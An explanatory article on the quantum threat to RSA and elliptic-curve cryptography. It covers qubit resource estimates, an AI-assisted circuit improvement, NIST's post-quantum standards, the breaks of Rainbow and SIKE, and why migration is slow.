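A forged signature does harm only if somebody accepts it. When a customer logs in to a bank today, the bank checks the signature immediately, so someone who learns to forge signatures in ten years cannot go back and log in. Replacing the vulnerable signature schemes completely before forgery becomes possible therefore prevents the harm.

Some signature keys are hard to replace, however. A device may leave the factory with a built-in key for checking software updates. If nobody can change that key, an attacker who can break the signature scheme will be able to forge updates that the device accepts for the rest of its life.

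Cryptocurrencies have a similar problem, because whoever can sign for a coin can spend it. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are both dormant and vulnerable to a quantum attacker. Some of the owners have lost their private keys, so they cannot sign the transaction that would move their coins to a safer scheme. Those coins will stay exposed even if every active user migrates.

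### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca summed up the timing problem with three numbers. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until an attacker has a cryptographically relevant quantum computer. If

> x + y > z,

some data will become readable while it still needs to be secret. The last message under the old scheme goes out y years from now and must stay secret for another x years, so the old scheme has to hold for x + y years in total.

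Suppose that a medical record must stay confidential for 20 years, that the hospital needs 10 years to migrate, and that the machine arrives in 6. Then x + y is 30, which is more than 6. An attacker who copies a record today can read it in year 6, 14 years too early. From year 6 to year 10, the hospital is still sending records that the attacker can read almost at once. To avoid any exposure, the hospital would have had to finish migrating 14 years ago.

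For the signature on a login, x is 0. With the same migration and the same machine, x + y is 10, still more than 6, so forgers have four years to exploit the old scheme. The hospital can still prevent this by migrating in six years instead of ten, but it can no longer protect the records that attackers have already copied.

Ten years is a realistic figure for y, the time a migration takes. Dustin Moody, a cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, estimates that past transitions took 10 to 15 years, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption*.

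The inequality simplifies by assuming that someone has copied every record and would consider each one worth attacking, and that z is known. In practice, z is the least certain of the three quantities because it depends on how large a machine the attack needs and how quickly engineers can build one.

### How researchers estimate the size of the machine

Physical qubits are unreliable. Most estimates assume hardware that makes about one error in every thousand operations, but an attack on RSA needs billions of operations in a row. Quantum error correction addresses this by spreading the state of one *logical* qubit over many physical qubits. The machine repeatedly measures certain combinations of them, which reveals errors without revealing the data. Adding physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable, but only if the physical error rate is below a threshold.

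The best-understood method of quantum error correction is the surface code, which suits a flat chip because each physical qubit interacts only with its nearest neighbours. Each logical qubit requires hundreds to more than a thousand physical qubits.

To estimate what an attack requires, researchers start with a circuit for Shor's algorithm and count its logical qubits and its *Toffoli gates*, which flip one bit if two others are both 1. Arithmetic requires huge numbers of these gates, and each takes substantial resources to perform reliably, so they largely determine how long the attack takes. The researchers then use assumptions about the hardware to convert both counts into physical qubits and hours.

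### Estimates for RSA-2048

Estimates from the first half of the 2010s put the number of physical qubits needed to break a 2,048-bit RSA key at about a billion. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) reduced the figure to 20 million. This estimate assumed a flat grid of qubits with connections between neighbours, one error per thousand gates, one microsecond for each round of error correction, and ten microseconds for the control electronics to react to a measurement.

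Six years later, Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, kept all these assumptions and got below one million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. Much of the saving came from the arithmetic. The 2019 circuit used about 6,200 logical qubits, roughly three for each bit of the key. The new one builds on a method published in 2024 by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher and never writes out the full 2,048-bit result:

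1. It replaces the large calculation with about 21,000 small ones, each modulo a different 21-bit prime.
2. For each prime, it computes a remainder and adds that remainder's contribution to a running total. (The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that the remainders together determine the full number.)
3. It keeps only the leading 33 bits of the total, and erases each remainder before starting on the next prime.

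The total is slightly wrong, so the function repeats only approximately. The period can still be found if the measurement does not pick up the small errors in the last digits, so the circuit adds a random-looking offset to the total to hide them. The circuit needs only about 1,400 logical qubits, of which 1,280 are idle most of the time. Gidney stores the idle ones in a denser code, which uses 430 physical qubits for each instead of 1,352. Including the space for processing, the machine needs 897,864 physical qubits, which he rounds up to a million for safety. One run takes about 12 hours and the attack needs about nine runs, so it takes roughly five days.

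The 2025 design needs one million qubits, down from 20 million in the 2019 design, but it runs for much longer. Multiplying qubits by time gives about 6.7 million qubit-days for the 2019 design and 4.5 million for the 2025 design, a reduction of only a third. The 2025 design is still more worrying, because a shortage of qubits is a major reason today's hardware can't carry out the attack, while an extra week of running time matters little to an attacker who has waited years for a secret.

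Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware. The lower estimates that appeared in 2026 are based on different hardware assumptions.

Webster, Berent and colleagues at Iceberg Quantum, a company in Sydney, estimate in *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) that fewer than 100,000 qubits could break RSA-2048 in about a month. They keep Gidney's error rate and timings but replace the surface code with quantum low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which pack many logical qubits into one block and so need far fewer physical qubits per logical qubit. The drawback is that the chip must connect qubits that are not neighbours.

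Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, doubt that this is the easier machine to build. Each qubit would need ten connections, which a flat layout cannot provide. They also say that nobody has simulated the codes extensively or found an efficient decoder, the program that works out from the measurements which errors have occurred. They think a flat chip with several times as many qubits is better understood and probably more feasible. Google builds flat chips, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but their objections are specific and others share the main one. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, the computer scientist Aaronson found the claim entirely plausible, though he had not checked the details and also worried most about the long-distance connections. He had already assumed that better codes would reduce the number of qubits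 needed. He did not know how far this result brought the date forward, but guessed a few months.

Connections over a distance are easier if the qubits can move. In neutral-atom machines, each qubit is an atom held in a beam of laser light, and the machine can move the atoms around. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the California company Oratomic, designed attacks for such a machine in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*. The attacks would be slow. They assume a millisecond for each round of error correction, a thousand times longer than Gidney assumed, and a recent experiment on a smaller system took several milliseconds. At one millisecond per round, factoring an RSA-2048 key would take 97 days with about 102,000 atoms, or years with 11,000 to 14,000.

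The lowest estimate of the qubits needed to break RSA in days comes from the French company Alice & Bob. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the attack would take 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. Qubits are subject to two kinds of error, bit flips and phase flips. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits that make bit flips very rare, so the error-correcting code has to correct only phase flips. The estimate assumes that no bit flips happen during the computation, which requires each qubit to go about a hundred years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If the interval were an hour, the attack would need about 45,000 qubits and an extra layer of error correction.

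| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | flat grid, surface code |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | the same |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | under 100,000 | about a month | longer-range connections, LDPC codes |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | about 102,000 | 97 days | movable atoms, 1 millisecond per round |
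| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | cat qubits, about 100 years between bit flips |

The estimates that fell from a billion qubits to one million rested on comparable assumptions. The later figures describe different machines, each with at least one feature that nobody has demonstrated at the necessary scale, so they do not show that the same attack needs ten or forty times fewer qubits. But these designs give attackers more ways to build a working machine, and only one has to succeed.

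### An AI-assisted improvement to the attack

An AI system has contributed to the attack itself. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, dated 22 November 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to redesign Gidney's circuit. The new circuit needs 0.98 billion Toffoli gates and 2,433 logical qubits to factor an RSA-2048 key. By the same method of counting, Gidney's published version needs 6.4 billion gates and 1,435 logical qubits. Part of the difference comes from using more qubits. With more qubits and different settings, Gidney's circuit can get down to about 4.5 billion gates, and the new circuit uses 78 percent fewer than that.

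Most of the saving comes from doing fewer table lookups. Gidney's circuit works through the primes one at a time and looks up precomputed values for each. The address of the lookup, a short section of the exponent, is the same for every prime, so the new circuit performs one lookup for a batch of up to 24 primes. Larger batches normally need more working space, so the search also reorganized the other stages of the calculation to make room.

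Sharma and Lau (2026) independently arrived at this project's central idea, shared lookups, in the same month. In *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, they used batches of up to eight primes and reached 2.55 billion gates on 1,806 logical qubits. The AI-driven search took the idea considerably further.

Such a circuit is difficult to check because, to save space, some of its registers are slightly too short and overflow about once in ten billion cases, which random tests would almost never catch. Li and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the damage from overflows. They also ran two separate checking programs on six of the circuits, covering every prime. They report that the model generated the main improvements and that they checked the proofs, circuits and final claims themselves. The compiler and the checking programs are public, so others can test the result without trusting the model.

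The paper does not estimate the number of physical qubits or the running time. The circuit needs more logical qubits than Gidney's, and sharing lookups adds many simpler gates, up to almost ninety for each Toffoli gate. Sharma and Lau found that wide sharing saves time on surface-code machines but slows down a compact neutral-atom machine. The attack has become less demanding in theory, but nobody has yet worked out how much smaller or faster an actual machine could be as a result.

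### Estimates for elliptic curves

Aaronson expects quantum computers to break elliptic-curve keys a little before RSA keys, because elliptic-curve keys are much shorter and the amount of computation Shor's algorithm needs depends mainly on key length.

Babbush and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses, on hardware assumptions like Gidney's. One version of their circuit uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates and takes 23 minutes. The other uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates and takes 18 minutes. Half of the computation does not depend on the victim's key, so an attacker can do it in advance and finish 9 to 12 minutes after seeing the key. A Bitcoin payment reveals the key about ten minutes, on average, before the network records the payment. Under idealized conditions, the attacker would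 have just under a 41 percent chance of redirecting the payment in time.

These timings also show how much protection forward secrecy provides. At about 20 minutes per key, one machine could decrypt roughly 25,000 recorded sessions a year, which is a tiny fraction of the world's traffic but plenty for an intelligence agency with specific targets.

Slower or less conventional hardware could carry out the attack with fewer qubits. Cain and colleagues estimate that it would take about ten days with 26,000 atoms, while Pappalardo and colleagues estimate about an hour with 29,588 cat qubits.

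Babbush and colleagues kept their circuits secret to avoid helping attackers, but published a zero-knowledge proof to show that the circuits exist. The proof shows that the secret circuit for the main step, adding two points on the curve, gave the right answers when their program ran it on 9,000 random inputs. Secrecy did not delay others for long. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), an independent team openly published a construction with comparable resource requirements in June. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) lists in its references a design from the company Initio Intelligence that needs even fewer resources, with 24.9 to 28.2 million Toffoli gates.

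Aaronson had wondered whether researchers should still publish such results. The cryptographer Nadia Heninger persuaded him that they should, perhaps after a short delay, because defenders need the warning. If more groups withhold their best circuits, the published figures will overstate what a well-informed attacker needs.

### The machines that exist

*Quantum Horizon* (2026) reports that the largest processors have between 1,000 and 1,200 physical qubits, citing a 1,121-qubit chip from IBM and a 1,180-atom array from Atom Computing. Google's elliptic-curve attack needs about 400 times as many qubits, and Gidney's attack on RSA needs about 800 times as many.

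The gap looks much smaller when measured in logical qubits, but that count leaves out their reliability. A team from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra has demonstrated up to 96 logical qubits, and the elliptic-curve attack needs 1,200. In Gidney's design, a logical qubit must fail no more than about once in 10^15 rounds of error correction, or about thirty years of continuous operation at a microsecond per round.

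Quantum hardware has become more reliable. Google's 105-qubit Willow chip operates below the error threshold, so adding physical qubits lowers the error rate of its logical qubits. Cain and colleagues report error-corrected computation on up to 500 atoms, while a separate experiment held 6,100 atoms in place without computing with them. Cain and colleagues believe these advances are compatible, but nobody has yet combined them in one machine.

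Hardware progress explains none of the fall in the estimates for a given type of machine. *Quantum Horizon* makes this point about elliptic curves, where the number of Toffoli gates needed for an attack fell from more than 100 billion in 2017 to under 100 million in 2026 "with no change in hardware". Babbush and colleagues compare this to a race in which the runners advance while the finish line moves towards them. Better hardware and lower requirements both shorten z, but defenders have to watch for them in different ways. A larger machine takes years and a great deal of money to build, whereas a better circuit can appear suddenly, costs almost nothing to copy, and would work on a machine already built for other purposes.

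### Forecasts and the sceptics' case

The Korea Times reports that some experts, whom it does not name, see a significant chance that a cryptographically relevant quantum computer will emerge between 2029 and 2031. Gidney did not expect one by 2030 when he published his estimate, but he still supported a proposal to discourage vulnerable systems after 2030 and ban them after 2035, explaining that "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." Google has set 2029 as the target for its migration. That date reflects how much risk Google will accept and does not mean that it expects such a computer that year.

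The mathematician Gil Kalai, one of the most radical sceptics, has argued for years that noise will always prevent quantum computers from becoming reliable enough to break the vulnerable schemes. Experiments with error rates below the threshold for error correction count against this view, but so far they have involved only small systems.

A more modest argument for doubt is that existing machines are hundreds of times too small for the attacks whose assumptions are best understood. The attacks that need only tens of thousands of qubits rely on features that no one has yet demonstrated, and companies with a commercial interest in the technology proposed most of them. Sceptics also point out that quantum computers running Shor's algorithm have so far factored only very small numbers, such as 15 and 21.

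Babbush and colleagues dispute that small demonstrations are a useful measure, because they expect progress to come in jumps as engineers overcome successive obstacles to scaling. Once error correction works well enough to break a 32-bit curve, a 256-bit curve may follow soon after. By the time someone publicly breaks a 32-bit curve, it might therefore be too late to migrate. The figures for cat qubits partly support this. Pappalardo and colleagues propose a 512-bit discrete logarithm, which ordinary computers can already solve, as a first milestone. It would take 6,656 cat qubits. Breaking RSA-2048 would require a machine only about three and a half times larger, though its qubits would also have to go far longer between bit flips.

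If this is right, the lack of factoring records is weak evidence that the machine is far away. The number of logical qubits and their error rates are better indicators, and sceptics can still point to a large gap on both. But outsiders may no longer be able to track these indicators as the technology advances. Babbush and colleagues expect laboratories to become more secretive as they get closer to building the machine, and think the first sign that it works could be a theft of cryptocurrency.

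How much the disagreement matters depends on x, the number of years the data must stay secret. If x is 20 and the migration takes 10 years (y = 10), the hospital's records are safe only if no attacker gets the machine in the next 30 years, until the mid-2050s. Doubting that it will arrive by 2030, or even 2040, therefore gives the hospital no reason to wait. For a login signature, x is 0, so a ten-year migration is quick enough if the machine arrives after 2036, and the sceptics' case could change the decision.

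## How were the replacement schemes chosen and tested?

As with factoring, nobody has proved that the problems behind post-quantum cryptography are hard, so designers have to rely on problems that capable people have tried and failed to solve. To organize such attempts, NIST invited cryptographers from any country in 2016 to submit encryption and signature schemes that run on ordinary computers and resist quantum attackers. Each team had to publish its specification, working code and an analysis of known attacks, and anyone, including rival teams, could then try to break the scheme. At the lowest of NIST's five security levels, breaking a scheme had to be at least as hard as finding the key of a 128-bit symmetric cipher.

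### From 69 candidates to three standards

NIST received 82 submissions by the November 2017 deadline and accepted 69 as complete. After three rounds of public review and attack, it selected four schemes in July 2022. It published standards for three of them on 13 August 2024, according to NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), a status page last updated in June 2026. NIST selected a fifth scheme, HQC, after an extra round.

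| Scheme (original name) | Standard | Purpose | Underlying mathematics | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM (Kyber) | FIPS 203 | agreeing on a secret key | structured lattices | final |
| ML-DSA (Dilithium) | FIPS 204 | signatures | structured lattices | final |
| SLH-DSA (SPHINCS+) | FIPS 205 | signatures | hash functions | final |
| FN-DSA (Falcon) | FIPS 206 | signatures | structured lattices | in development |
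| HQC | FIPS 207 (planned) | agreeing on a secret key | error-correcting codes | selected in March 2025 |

FN-DSA is attractive because its signatures are short, about 666 bytes compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA. But signing uses floating-point arithmetic, which different machines can round differently, and the discrepancies can leak information about the key. Perlner's *FIPS 206 Status Update*, a NIST talk from September 2025, listed this among the special challenges and described the draft standard as "basically written, awaiting approval". *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure* (Massimo, Kampanakis and colleagues, May 2026) still called the standard forthcoming.

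NIST is also evaluating additional signature schemes, whose candidates have included another lattice scheme, HAWK.

### Learning with errors

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on learning with errors, the problem of solving slightly wrong linear equations. Suppose the secret is x = 4 and y = 9, and all arithmetic is modulo 17. Without errors, three equations about the secret might be:

> 3x + 5y = 6
>
> 7x + 2y = 12
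>
> 5x + 9y = 16

Anyone can solve these by elimination. Multiplying the first equation by 2 and the second by 5 gives both a 10y term. Subtracting then leaves 29x = 48, so x = 4 and y = 9.

Adding errors of 1, −1 and 0 changes the right-hand sides to 7, 11 and 16. The same elimination then gives x = 2 and y = 7, which satisfies the first two equations but makes the left-hand side of the third equal to 5 instead of 16. Elimination multiplied the errors by 2 and 5 before combining them, so two errors of size 1 became an error of 7, nearly half the modulus.

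An attacker who knows that each error is −1, 0 or 1 can still solve the toy problem by guessing. The first two equations have nine possible combinations of errors. For each combination, the attacker corrects the two equations, solves them and checks the solution against the third. Only x = 4 and y = 9 brings the third equation within 1 of its published value. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. The middle version of ML-KEM has 768 unknowns, a modulus of 3,329 and errors between −2 and 2, so this attack would need up to 5^768 guesses, or about 10^537.

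The noisy equations can serve as a public key. To encrypt one bit, the sender adds some of them together. For example, the first and third add up to 8x + 14y = 6. To send a 0, the sender transmits this equation unchanged. To send a 1, the sender first adds 8, about half the modulus of 17, to the right-hand side, making it 14. The recipient knows x and y and calculates that 8x + 14y is really 5. A right-hand side of 6 is off by only 1, so the bit is 0, while 14 is off by 9, about half the modulus, so the bit is 1. ML-KEM works on the same principle.

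Attacks that treat the problem as one about lattices work much better than guessing. In the toy example, the lattice is the set of all triples of whole numbers that have the same remainders modulo 17 as (3x + 5y, 7x + 2y, 5x + 9y) for some whole numbers x and y. These triples form a regular grid in three dimensions. The published values (7, 11, 16) are close to the grid point (6, 12, 16), so an attacker can recover the secret by finding the nearest grid point.

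Finding the shortest nonzero vector in a grid is easy in three dimensions but appears to be very hard in hundreds. Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, explains that the attacker may know only a set of long vectors that generate the grid. Much shorter vectors exist, but they are complicated combinations of the long ones. The LLL algorithm of 1982 runs in polynomial time but can return a vector exponentially longer than the shortest one.

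### Structured lattices

Schemes that use completely random equations have large keys. FrodoKEM, an unstructured candidate in NIST's competition, has a public key of 15,632 bytes, compared with 1,184 bytes for ML-KEM at the same security level.

ML-KEM saves space by repeating coefficients in a pattern. The coefficients form a table of 768 rows and 768 columns, divided into nine square blocks. Within a block, each column is the previous one shifted down one place, with the bottom number moved to the top and its sign reversed. For example, a column of 3, 5, 8 would be followed by −8, 3, 5 and then −5, −8, 3. Each block can be rebuilt from its first column, so 2,304 numbers are enough to specify all 589,824 in the table. The pattern also speeds up the arithmetic and lets one set of equations carry a 256-bit message.

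A lattice with this kind of added symmetry is called a structured lattice. Attackers might be able to exploit the symmetry, which a random lattice lacks. Researchers have found efficient quantum algorithms that compute fairly short vectors in some highly symmetrical lattices from number theory. Those algorithms did not extend to the less symmetrical lattices of ML-KEM, and NIST accepted the risk to get small keys and fast software.

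### What the lattice proofs establish

A cryptographic scheme generates its keys at random, so it needs a problem that is hard for nearly all random choices. A problem can be hard in the worst case and still easy most of the time. Factoring an arbitrary whole number is an example, because half of all whole numbers are even.

In 2005 the computer scientist Oded Regev addressed this concern for learning with errors by proving that an efficient algorithm for random instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in every lattice of a related dimension. If quantum computers can't efficiently find such vectors in even a few lattices, then they can't efficiently solve random instances of learning with errors either. Cryptographers call this a worst-case to average-case reduction, and no comparable theorem is known for the numbers that RSA uses.

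The theorem still assumes that the worst-case problem is hard, which is more or less plausible depending on how short the vectors have to be. Aaronson notes that finding a vector within a constant factor of the shortest is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. Finding one within an exponential factor is easy. Lattice cryptography relies on the range in between, where the problem is almost certainly not NP-hard and the evidence that it is hard is that nobody has found a fast algorithm.

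The theorem also doesn't cover the deployed schemes. The cryptographer Smart points out in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* that it requires larger errors than ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. With 768 unknowns, the errors would need a standard deviation of at least about 22, while in ML-KEM it is about 1. With larger errors, the recipient could no longer tell a 0 from a 1 unless the designers increased the modulus and the size of the keys. Similar theorems exist for structured lattices, but their worst case covers only lattices with the same symmetry, so they offer no protection if the symmetry itself is the weakness.

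Designers therefore base key sizes on the best published attacks, and treat the proof only as a reason to think that the general design is sound. According to Smart, they usually run a program that estimates how many operations each known lattice attack would need against a given set of parameters, and consider the parameters secure if even the fastest attack needs more than 2^128.

### Signatures from hash functions

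SLH-DSA doesn't use lattices. It builds on a scheme that Leslie Lamport devised in the 1970s. To prepare to sign one bit, the signer picks two random strings and publishes the hash of each. The signer reveals the first string to sign a 0 and the second to sign a 1, and anyone can check the revealed string by hashing it. A forger would have to find an input that produces a given hash.

To sign a long message, the signer first hashes it to 256 bits and then signs each bit with its own pair of strings. At 32 bytes per string, the signature is 8,192 bytes long. Each set of strings can safely sign only one message, because a second signature would reveal more strings, which a forger could combine with those from the first. SLH-DSA uses more compact schemes of the same kind and links a vast number of one-time keys through trees of hashes, so that a single 32-byte public key can be used to verify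 signatures made with any of them.

SLH-DSA requires weaker assumptions than lattice signatures such as ML-DSA because it needs only a good hash function. ML-DSA needs a hard lattice problem as well as a good hash function, since it hashes each message before signing it, and an attacker who could find two messages with the same hash could forge its signatures. Like symmetric ciphers, hash functions have no known pattern for Shor's algorithm to exploit, and longer hashes are enough to resist Grover's algorithm.

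The drawback of SLH-DSA is that its signatures are long and slow to produce. The shortest are 7,856 bytes, more than three times as long as the shortest from ML-DSA and over 120 times as long as a typical 64-byte elliptic-curve signature. In April 2026 NIST published a draft that adds versions with shorter signatures, made possible by limiting how many messages each key can sign.

### Two candidates that fell to ordinary computers

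In 2022 researchers broke two prominent candidates without a quantum computer. One was Rainbow, a 2005 scheme that was one of three signature finalists. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many unknowns. The message determines the right-hand sides, and a signature is a solution to the resulting equations. The signer can solve them easily with a secret family of vectors that make every left-hand side zero.

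Beullens found a way to recover that family in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022). The attack picks a vector at random and derives 64 linear equations from it. About one time in 15, one of the secret vectors satisfies all of them. Each linear equation eliminates an unknown, and here they reduce a system with 96 unknowns to one with 31. A laptop needs three hours and 32 minutes to solve the smaller system or find that it has no solution. The full attack takes 53 hours on average and lowered the estimated work from 2^123 operations to 2^61.

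Those figures are for the lowest security level in the competition's second round. The Rainbow team had since increased its parameters, and Beullens estimates that the change makes the attack 2^8 times harder. The attack would then take about a year and a half on one laptop, or a few days on two hundred.

The other candidate, SIKE, was broken less than four weeks after NIST advanced it to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. Each user follows a secret chain of maps, called isogenies, from a public elliptic curve to another curve, which they publish. Finding the chain from the two curves alone seems hard even for quantum computers. But to agree on a shared key, both users must also publish where their secret maps send certain points.

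Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, used those points to recover the key. SIKE is built on SIDH, a protocol from 2011. Their attack relies on Ernst Kani's 1997 theorem about surfaces built from two elliptic curves. The attacker guesses the first few steps of the secret chain, uses the published points to construct such a surface, and computes a map from it to another surface. The new surface splits into two curves if the guess is right and almost certainly doesn't if it is wrong, so the attacker can confirm the secret a few steps at a time instead of guessing the whole chain at once.

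The first version of their program took 62 minutes on a single processor core to break the smallest parameter set and less than 21 hours to break the largest. A later version broke the smallest in about ten minutes. The best previous general attack on that set would have needed roughly 2^108 steps. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a reduced version of SIKE, and the program did so in less than five minutes (Sutherland, 2022, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*).

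Anyone who had replaced elliptic-curve encryption with SIKE alone would have been less secure, because an attacker with a laptop could now read their traffic. This is one argument for hybrid schemes, which combine an old method with a new one.

### Chen's claim against lattices

On 10 April 2024, the cryptographer Yilei Chen claimed in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* to have found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors when the modulus is large enough compared with the errors. The algorithm, if correct, would also have found fairly short vectors in every lattice, by Regev's theorem.

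The algorithm was supposed to recover the secret and the errors from noisy equations. Each run of a nine-step quantum procedure would yield one exact linear equation in those unknowns, and after enough runs, Gaussian elimination would solve for them.

The claimed algorithm would not have broken the NIST standards. With errors as small as ML-KEM's, it needed a modulus of at least roughly the square of the number of unknowns. For 768 unknowns, that is about 590,000, but ML-KEM's modulus is only 3,329. Aaronson still thought that if the result was correct, the standard schemes would be in a precarious position, because a further improvement of the same general kind could break them. He asked leading experts for a verdict, and a week after the announcement none was ready to give one.

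On 18 April Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step of Chen's algorithm. Chen withdrew the claim in a note saying that he did not know how to fix the error, which Schneier (2024) reproduces in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*. *Exact Coset Sampling for Quantum Lattice Algorithms* (2025) later obtained linear equations of the kind Chen wanted, but only under five additional conditions on the earlier steps. Readers of Aaronson's blog recalled that Shor and Lior Eldar had claimed a quantum algorithm for a related lattice problem in 2016, and that Regev soon found a mistake in it.

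Cryptographers disagreed about what to conclude. Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, reports a discussion between Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, and Craig Gentry, who used lattices to build the first scheme for computing on encrypted data. Shamir considered the result psychologically significant because it showed how much remained to be discovered about quantum attacks on lattices. Gentry replied, in essence, that an attack that doesn't work changes nothing. He is right that the best known attack stayed the same. But the episode supports Shamir's view, because experts had to check a long calculation line by line. If they had already searched this area thoroughly, they could probably have said quickly why the approach must fail.

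### How much does survival prove?

The case for every scheme NIST selected rests heavily on many people having tried and failed to break it. This evidence is stronger the more likely they were to find a weakness if there was one. Suppose a scheme has a 50 percent chance of having a serious weakness, and its examiners would have a 90 percent chance of finding that weakness. If they find nothing, the probability of a weakness drops from 50 percent to 9 percent. If they would have only a 10 percent chance of finding it, the probability drops to 47 percent.

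The number of years a scheme has survived is a poor measure of that likelihood. Beullens notes that attacks on Rainbow seemed to have stabilized after 2008, until the NIST competition motivated people to look again. For much of the time in between, few people had been trying to break it. The renewed scrutiny led to improved attacks, and the Rainbow team enlarged the keys. In 2021 another attack cut the security of the lowest level by a factor of 2^20. The team argued that Rainbow still met NIST's requirements, but it was broken a year later.

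SIKE had received more attention, but from people who were not using the mathematics that eventually broke it. The attack relied on a theorem older than SIKE that nobody had connected to the scheme. A failure to find an attack is therefore evidence mainly that the kinds of attack people have tried do not work. These failures do not entirely discredit public scrutiny, which found both weaknesses before NIST had standardized either scheme. Lattice schemes faced the same scrutiny, after decades of earlier work on lattices, and nobody broke ML-KEM or ML-DSA with an ordinary computer during the competition.

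The evidence is much weaker for quantum attackers. RSA had survived 16 years of attacks when Shor presented his algorithm, but almost nobody had been looking for quantum attacks, so its survival was almost no evidence about whether one existed. The evidence for lattices is better, since researchers have looked for quantum attacks on them for more than twenty years. Chen lists several techniques behind earlier quantum speedups, including the period finding in Shor's algorithm, that do not seem to help against general lattices. But Schneier observes that researchers have studied quantum attacks far less than classical ones. He also points out that lattices are periodic, and that Shor's algorithm works by finding a hidden period, though of a simpler kind.

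Quantum attacks are also harder to research because nobody can yet run a large quantum algorithm. Beullens tested his ideas on small examples, and Castryck and Decru could run their program, but the inventor of a large quantum algorithm has to prove on paper that it works, and may abandon a promising idea for lack of a proof. Once large quantum computers exist, attackers will be able to experiment, and they may find methods that would have been very hard to discover by theory alone.

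### The backup scheme

NIST responded to this uncertainty by standardizing schemes with different mathematical foundations. It selected HQC as an alternative to ML-KEM in case lattice-based schemes are broken. HQC relies on the difficulty of correcting errors in a random-looking code. When NIST chose HQC, it planned to publish a draft standard in early 2026 and the final version in 2027, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Announces HQC as Fifth Standardized Post Quantum Algorithm*. In June 2026, NIST's status page listed the selection but no draft.

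Like the lattice problem, HQC's problem consists of linear equations with errors, but the arithmetic is modulo 2 and the errors are rare instead of small. HQC also resembles the lattice schemes in using repeating patterns to shorten its keys. The best known attacks on codes and lattices are quite different, so a better lattice attack would not necessarily affect HQC. But a new quantum method for removing errors from linear equations might threaten both.

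NIST had an older option in the same round, Classic McEliece, which builds on a code-based scheme from 1978 and has one of the longest records of surviving attack. NIST's *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection* confirms that the agency did not select it. Classic McEliece's public keys are at least 261,120 bytes long, more than 200 times the size of ML-KEM's.

SLH-DSA would still work for signatures if lattice-based and code-based schemes were both broken, but there is no equivalent for agreeing on a secret key. In 1989 Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich proved that no construction can turn a hash function into a secure key exchange if it uses the function only as a black box, so key exchange has to rely on problems with more mathematical structure.

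## Why does replacing cryptography take so long?

More than two years after NIST published its first post-quantum standards, almost every website still proves its identity with an RSA or elliptic-curve signature. Programming the new algorithms is a small part of the work. Many suppliers build cryptography into their products, and those products have to keep communicating with one another throughout the change.

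### What has to change

Consider a bank that wants its customers to log in over a fully post-quantum connection. NIST's migration guide, known as IR 8547, covers network protocols, software libraries, cryptographic hardware, certificate infrastructure and applications (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*). For the bank, the work runs roughly in this order:

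1. A standards body adds the new algorithms to TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, so that browsers and servers use the same format.
2. Programmers add them to the libraries that other software relies on, such as OpenSSL.
3. Manufacturers add them to hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices that hold the bank's private keys, and submit the devices for official testing.
4. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, issue certificates with post-quantum signatures, and browser makers accept them.
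5. The bank updates its own applications and the ones it buys.

The bank controls only the last step. It also has to find all its cryptography, and Benjamin Vigouroux of Orange Business told The Korea Times that most organizations do not fully know where theirs is. Cloudflare relays traffic for a large share of the world's websites and has worked on post-quantum cryptography for almost a decade, yet it is building an AI tool to find the cryptography in its own code, according to *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration* (2026).

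The new schemes also take up more space. A browser opens a connection by sending a public value, which is 32 bytes long for a common elliptic-curve exchange and 1,184 bytes for the middle version of ML-KEM. With the larger value, the opening message often doesn't fit in a single packet. The TLS standard had always allowed the message to be split, but some servers and firewalls had only received it in one piece, and they dropped the connection when it arrived in two.

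Signatures cause more trouble, because a typical TLS connection involves five signatures and two public keys. Together these take up about 450 bytes with elliptic curves and 14,724 bytes with the smallest version of ML-DSA, which has 2,420-byte signatures and 1,312-byte public keys. Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, warns of significant difficulties where bandwidth is scarce, as in GPS signals and messages between vehicles.

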